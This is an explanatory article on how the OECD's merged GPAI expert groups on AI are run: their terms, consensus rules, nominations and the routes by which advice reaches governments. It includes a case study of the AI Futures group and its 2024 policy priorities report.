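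Experts serve one-year terms. The co-chairs and staff renew those who attend and contribute, provided the group still needs their expertise. Staff may report an expert's attendance to the delegation that nominated them, which can suggest someone else for the following year. A government could therefore replace a nominee whose views it disliked, although the annual review is meant to check participation and expertise.

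The Secretariat chooses the groups' co-chairs after consulting member countries and relevant experts, and aims for a balance of government, business and civil society. The groups usually meet by video for 90 minutes every six to eight weeks. Members are expected to give at least two and a half hours a month, and co-chairs three to five. With so little time, experts can comment on a report but rarely write one, so the staff do most of the drafting.

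Staff record the meetings and may publish summaries that leave out who said what. Experts may not release drafts or other internal material without permission from whoever supplied it. They should put aside their own interests and those of their employers, and tell the staff and co-chairs about any conflict of interest. An expert with a conflict can withdraw from the discussion or send a replacement.

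The terms do not require experts to publicly declare their interests, which is a weakness when a group discusses how to regulate its members' employers. For example, staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta attended the first meeting of the Expert Group on AI Futures, which studies the long-term effects of AI.

### What happens when experts disagree

Co-chairs aim for full consensus, meaning nobody objects to a document or recommendation at the group's last meetings or through its official channels. They can also accept rough consensus, which requires agreement from at least 50% plus one of the participants. In the Plenary, however, a single delegate's objection can block a report.

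If a group cannot reach even rough consensus, staff may still use the discussion in a report, but they have to describe the disagreement neutrally.

Even with these rules, participants at the AI Futures group's November 2024 meeting wanted a clear process for handling disagreements and wanted publications to reflect them, according to the OECD's summary (OECD, 2025). One expert suggested showing the range of opinions instead of seeking consensus. The OECD was already collecting opinions in this way. At the same meeting, staff and two outside researchers presented a survey of 166 network members on risk thresholds, the points at which an advanced AI system would require extra precautions.

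### One expert community after the merger

The 2024 merger combined ONE AI's six groups with GPAI's four. According to the OECD, ONE AI alone had more than 350 experts that year, and the combined community had over 500 by July 2026.

The table shows the original ten groups and the subjects that have appeared since. Most of the names come from the OECD website's menu in January 2026. The menu lists subjects rather than groups, so some newer entries may not have an active group. The OECD separately names an expert group on agentic AI, meaning systems that can carry out tasks with some autonomy.

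| Origin | Groups or subjects |
|---|---|
| ONE AI | AI Futures; AI Incidents; AI Index; AI Risk & Accountability; AI, Data & Privacy; AI Compute and the Environment (formerly Compute & Climate) |
| GPAI | Data Governance; Future of Work; Innovation & Commercialisation; Responsible AI |
| Other subjects | Agentic AI; AI & Health; AI in Government; Generative AI |

The site's menu still listed all ten original subjects 18 months after the merger. The staff had planned to look for duplication between the groups, but Data Governance still appeared separately from AI, Data & Privacy.

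The three national centres help test ideas and turn them into practical projects: CEIMIA in Montreal, Inria in Paris and NICT in Tokyo. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes CEIMIA's role as bringing together experts and resources from universities, companies and civil society. The centres can also help set a group's agenda. In November 2024, Yuko Harayama, head of the Tokyo centre, presented the AI Futures group with three possible projects for 2025. GPAI members can also name national AI institutes to help develop projects in particular regions.

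The terms of reference let experts participate for one year at a time, whereas the concept note that GPAI approved in June 2024 sets no time limit. The two can be reconciled because the terms do not limit how often an expert can renew.

The two documents' rules on nominating experts are harder to reconcile. The concept note lets any GPAI member nominate experts. The terms give OECD countries their two places automatically, but a partner country needs an invitation from the co-chairs and staff. Applied literally, the terms would give India a weaker right to nominate experts than Iceland, despite GPAI's promise of equal footing.

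In March 2026 the OECD still had the ONE AI terms on its website, with no newer version. The staff may already follow different rules.

### How a report moves from experts to governments

Experts help staff with the outline and full text of a GPAI report before the Plenary decides whether to approve it. Experts have no final vote, and if delegates change a conclusion at the last stage, staff do not have to ask the experts whether they still agree.

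Experts' work can also reach governments with less official backing:

| Type of output | Control over the content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Approved report | The Plenary or an OECD committee | Published in the organisation's name |
| Working paper | Staff authors, often with comments from experts and delegates | The authors' own views |
| Affiliated project | Experts or a national centre | Linked to GPAI but outside its approved programme |

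Affiliated projects give experts the most freedom. They have their own logo and colours so that readers do not mistake them for work the Plenary has approved. The partnership does not fund them from its budget. The concept note says they could develop in a proposed "Lab, Incubator, and Academy".

The concept note does not explain what happens if a government objects during the three-week comment period. It also does not require members' approval, so an objection may not be enough to stop a project that has its own funding.

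### An example: the Expert Group on AI Futures

AIGO helped shape the AI Futures group before its first meeting on 13 July 2023, where staff presented a proposed vision for the group written with feedback from AIGO. According to the OECD, the group had 54 experts from at least 21 countries. Its co-chairs were the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein, a German government official.

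Under the plan, the group would list possible benefits, risks and policies, choose the most important, and make recommendations "for governments' review". In its concept note for the group, the OECD (2023) also promised a summary of every meeting and a final report with policy recommendations.

The experts supported the plan but did not want a forced consensus. They disagreed about the risks of open-source models and about how much attention to give artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the concept note describes as AI that could exceed human intelligence across a broad range of activities.

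#### Choosing the priorities

In August 2023, the staff began surveying the experts on 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 policy solutions. Experts scored each item from 0 to 10 for its importance and for how much a group of like-minded governments could do about it. The staff also calculated how widely the scores varied, to show where the experts disagreed.

To prepare scenarios for the next meeting, staff took the most important 20% of items and kept those that also ranked in the top half for what governments could do about them. This meant that a serious risk with no obvious solution could be dropped. In its summary of the September meeting, the OECD (2024) recorded the experts' concern that readers might mistake a low score on action for low priority. The staff agreed to explain the difference.

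By the group's fifth meeting, on 25 June 2024, the list had changed slightly to 38 risks, 21 benefits and 66 policy options. A draft report narrowed each category to ten. The meeting came right after two days of AIGO meetings, and AIGO delegates could attend. Rossi invited the experts to comment on the draft, and the staff planned to add their comments before AIGO reviewed it (OECD, 2024).

The group's work reached governments before the report came out. On 15–16 October, the OECD's Global Strategy Group discussed the future of AI governance at a meeting co-chaired by Canada and Greece. Schönstein later told the experts that their scenarios had been a key input.

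#### What the experts proposed and governments approved

The OECD published *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* on 14 November 2024, 16 months after the group first met. In a blog post, *AI's potential futures*, the OECD lists the report's ten policy priorities:

1. Set clearer rules, especially on who is liable when AI causes harm.
2. Restrict or prohibit harmful uses, known as "red lines".
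3. Require developers to disclose important information about their systems.
4. Manage risks throughout an AI system's life.
5. Reduce competitive pressure to put speed before safety.
6. Invest in AI safety research.
7. Prepare workers for disruption.
8. Give civil society a stronger role.
9. Prevent excessive concentration of power.
10. Direct policies at particular benefits, such as better healthcare.

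Publication did not commit governments to any of these measures. The OECD labels the report a policy paper and describes it as "informed by" the experts, which is weaker than calling it their joint conclusions. The meeting summaries show AIGO was due to review the draft, but do not record what delegates changed or which body gave final approval.

In September 2023, staff expected to publish two reports, one on benefits and risks and the other on solutions, but the 2024 report covered all three. The "recommendations" in the original plan also became "policy priorities". Governments may have wanted softer language, or staff may have wanted to avoid confusion with formal OECD Recommendations.

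#### What the group did next

In November 2024, Harayama presented proposed projects on agentic AI, red lines in high-risk industries, and designing AI systems to be safe from the start. GPAI's members were reviewing the same proposals. In the discussion, the experts generally preferred to focus on scenarios, where they thought the group had an advantage over other bodies.

In March 2025, the group began work on future AI capabilities and agentic AI, according to the OECD (2025). It did not start the proposed project on red lines. The experts' own preferences may partly explain this, so it is not good evidence that governments blocked the project.

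The capabilities work led to a paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, with four scenarios ranging from stalled to accelerating progress. The experts appear to have influenced its timescale. Staff and co-chairs had proposed looking ahead to 2035, but some experts thought AI could advance too quickly for such a distant date to be useful on its own. The OECD later reported that the study had contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026. The study is a working paper, not an approved report.

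The OECD describes *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, another working paper, as the work of its expert group on agentic AI, but the trade publication PPC Land reports that OECD staff members Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto prepared it. They presented it to the GPAI Plenary in November 2025 and discussed it at a workshop with more than 190 experts. A few staff members can therefore decide how to use comments from many experts.

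### Do staff and governments filter the advice?

Governments and OECD staff have many opportunities to influence the experts' work. Governments nominate many of the experts, while staff choose the co-chairs, write the drafts and decide how to summarise disagreements. Delegates also control the final text of approved reports. This influence is hard to measure because the confidentiality rules mean experts cannot freely publish an earlier draft to show what governments removed.

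The set of public summaries is also incomplete. In January 2026 the OECD's website had summaries for six of the AI Futures group's first seven meetings but none for the fourth, despite the original promise.

The official summary of the sixth meeting also omits a dispute. DeMello (2024), in *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge*, describes a "notable divide" over the risks of AGI, with most participants reluctant to make it a near-term priority. The summary mentions only disagreement about advanced AI in general. DeMello edits the website of the research company Emerj, whose chief executive belongs to the group and attended the meeting, so the article gives one participant's perspective. The omission is weak evidence of deliberate filtering, especially since the OECD had described the same dispute in detail after the June meeting.

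The published report also suggests that delegates do not always remove contentious ideas. Though they may have softened the wording, the report still called for bans on some uses of AI and for action against concentrated power, both of which governments and large companies could find unwelcome.

Some limits come from the OECD's remit. When one expert asked for more work on national security in June 2024, the Secretariat replied that defence was outside the organisation's responsibilities. The experts could discuss the subject, but an OECD report could offer few recommendations on it.

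The main argument for involving governments is that they are more likely to use advice they helped shape. GPAI's experts had more independence before the merger, but governments did not want policy recommendations from them. Experts can now hear delegates' concerns and adjust their proposals before a formal decision.

The Expert Group on AI Risk & Accountability is an example of how outside experts' work can reach governments. The OECD's plan for the group included turning its research into good practice for companies that need to identify and manage harm from AI. In January 2026, two OECD committees approved guidance on that subject. The plan does not show how much of the guidance came from the experts, but their work had a clear route to bodies that could adopt it.

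Government approval is therefore most useful when experts want to influence an official standard or guidance. It is less suitable for questions where the evidence is uncertain and experts disagree, such as AGI. The co-chairs and staff made a similar distinction in their ideas for the group's second year, which Rossi presented in June 2024. They proposed formal publications for subjects where members' support added the most value, and blog posts or working papers for more exploratory work.
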